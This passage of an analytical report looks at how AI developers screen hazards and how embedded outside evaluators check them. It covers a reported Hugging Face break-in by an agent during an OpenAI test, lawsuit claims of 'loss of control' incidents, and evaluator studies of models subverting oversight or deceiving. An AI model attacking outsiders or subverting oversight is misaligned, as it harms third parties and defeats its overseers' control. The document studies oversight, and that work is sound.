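Incidents provide another check. For each one, an investigator can ask whether the developer never listed the hazard, listed and dismissed it, or kept it but failed to control it. Only the second is a screening error. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI incidents across developers. Outsiders would find it hard to do because most developers do not explain their exclusions, so a hazard that a company dismissed often looks the same as one it never considered.

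The break-in at Hugging Face might be classed as a failure of control or as a wrongly dismissed hazard, depending on how specifically the hazard is defined. OpenAI already tracked cybersecurity and listed undermining safeguards as a Research Category in its framework, so at that general level the incident looks like a failure of control. But the staff who planned the evaluation may have dismissed the more specific hazard of agents attacking outsiders during a test. An investigator would need their planning documents to find out.

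California's lawsuit against OpenAI may soon provide more cases to study. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the incidents may differ greatly in seriousness. If the details become public, researchers could compare the 80 cases with the hazards OpenAI had listed beforehand. Even from a complete comparison, researchers would learn little about the rarest and worst hazards, because these have not yet caused any incidents.

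### Who checks the developers

Few developers describe strong internal checks. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit. Checking therefore depends heavily on outsiders, and the companies made several promises about them in September 2026.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access comparable to an employee's. These "embedded" evaluators could observe training and talk to staff instead of only testing a finished model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation company Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

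The White House accord of 29 September is broader but less specific. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), six companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions. They also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, so it imposes no legal penalty on a company that does less.

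California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. The fines give the state little power over dismissed hazards, because a company cannot easily violate its framework by neglecting a hazard the framework leaves out. Illinois has an audit law, but any mandatory audit will miss the omitted hazards if the auditor checks only whether the developer follows its framework. The auditor must also be able to judge whether the developer chose the right hazards.

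OpenAI took the first practical step in November, when it signed agreements with four outside organisations.

| Organisation | Task | Could it find a wrong dismissal? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert oversight | Only for this hazard |
| METR | Looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that existing tests may have missed | Yes, within that run |
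| Transluce | Six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Yes, where the evaluations leave something out |
| Goodfire | Studying the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Possibly, by accident |

Transluce's task comes closest to a review of screening. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will examine how well the evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce may notice if OpenAI has no test for some kind of misbehaviour. A second assessment, planned for early 2027, would look at how OpenAI uses the results when deciding whether to release a model.

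None of the four has the task of reviewing which hazards OpenAI leaves out of its framework, so nobody will examine its decision to drop persuasion, for example, unless the work happens to lead there. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The pilots are brief, the evaluators can speak only to certain staff, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so the scope may grow.

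### Independence and confidentiality

The companies choose their evaluators and often pay them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may still do honest work, but Accenture has more to lose from a harsh report than an independently funded non-profit would.

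The other main dispute is over confidentiality, because companies fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications in early October, although both had promised the evaluators editorial independence. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not ask to approve the full text.

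Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons and may ask Apollo to remove evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo can interview only staff whom OpenAI has authorised. In return, Apollo may publicly describe the limits on its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this disclosure an essential part of the pilot. Readers will then know when evidence is missing, even if they cannot judge what it would have shown.

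Employees may also hesitate to speak. OpenAI fired three people in October, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said, publicly or to CNBC, that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the case could discourage staff from mentioning a hazard that they think the company dismissed too quickly. It is valuable for staff to speak up because the reasons for dismissing a hazard may exist only in people's memories.

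Companies have less reason to keep dismissed hazards secret than most of what evaluators want to see. A list of these hazards and the grounds for dismissing them need not reveal how a company trains its models. Some entries might help an attacker, for instance by describing a weakness in a test, and the company could give those only to the evaluators or a regulator. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes four assurance levels for audits that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute has proposed. Even an audit at the lowest level could cover a developer's register of dismissals, since an auditor could read it and choose a random sample of entries within days.
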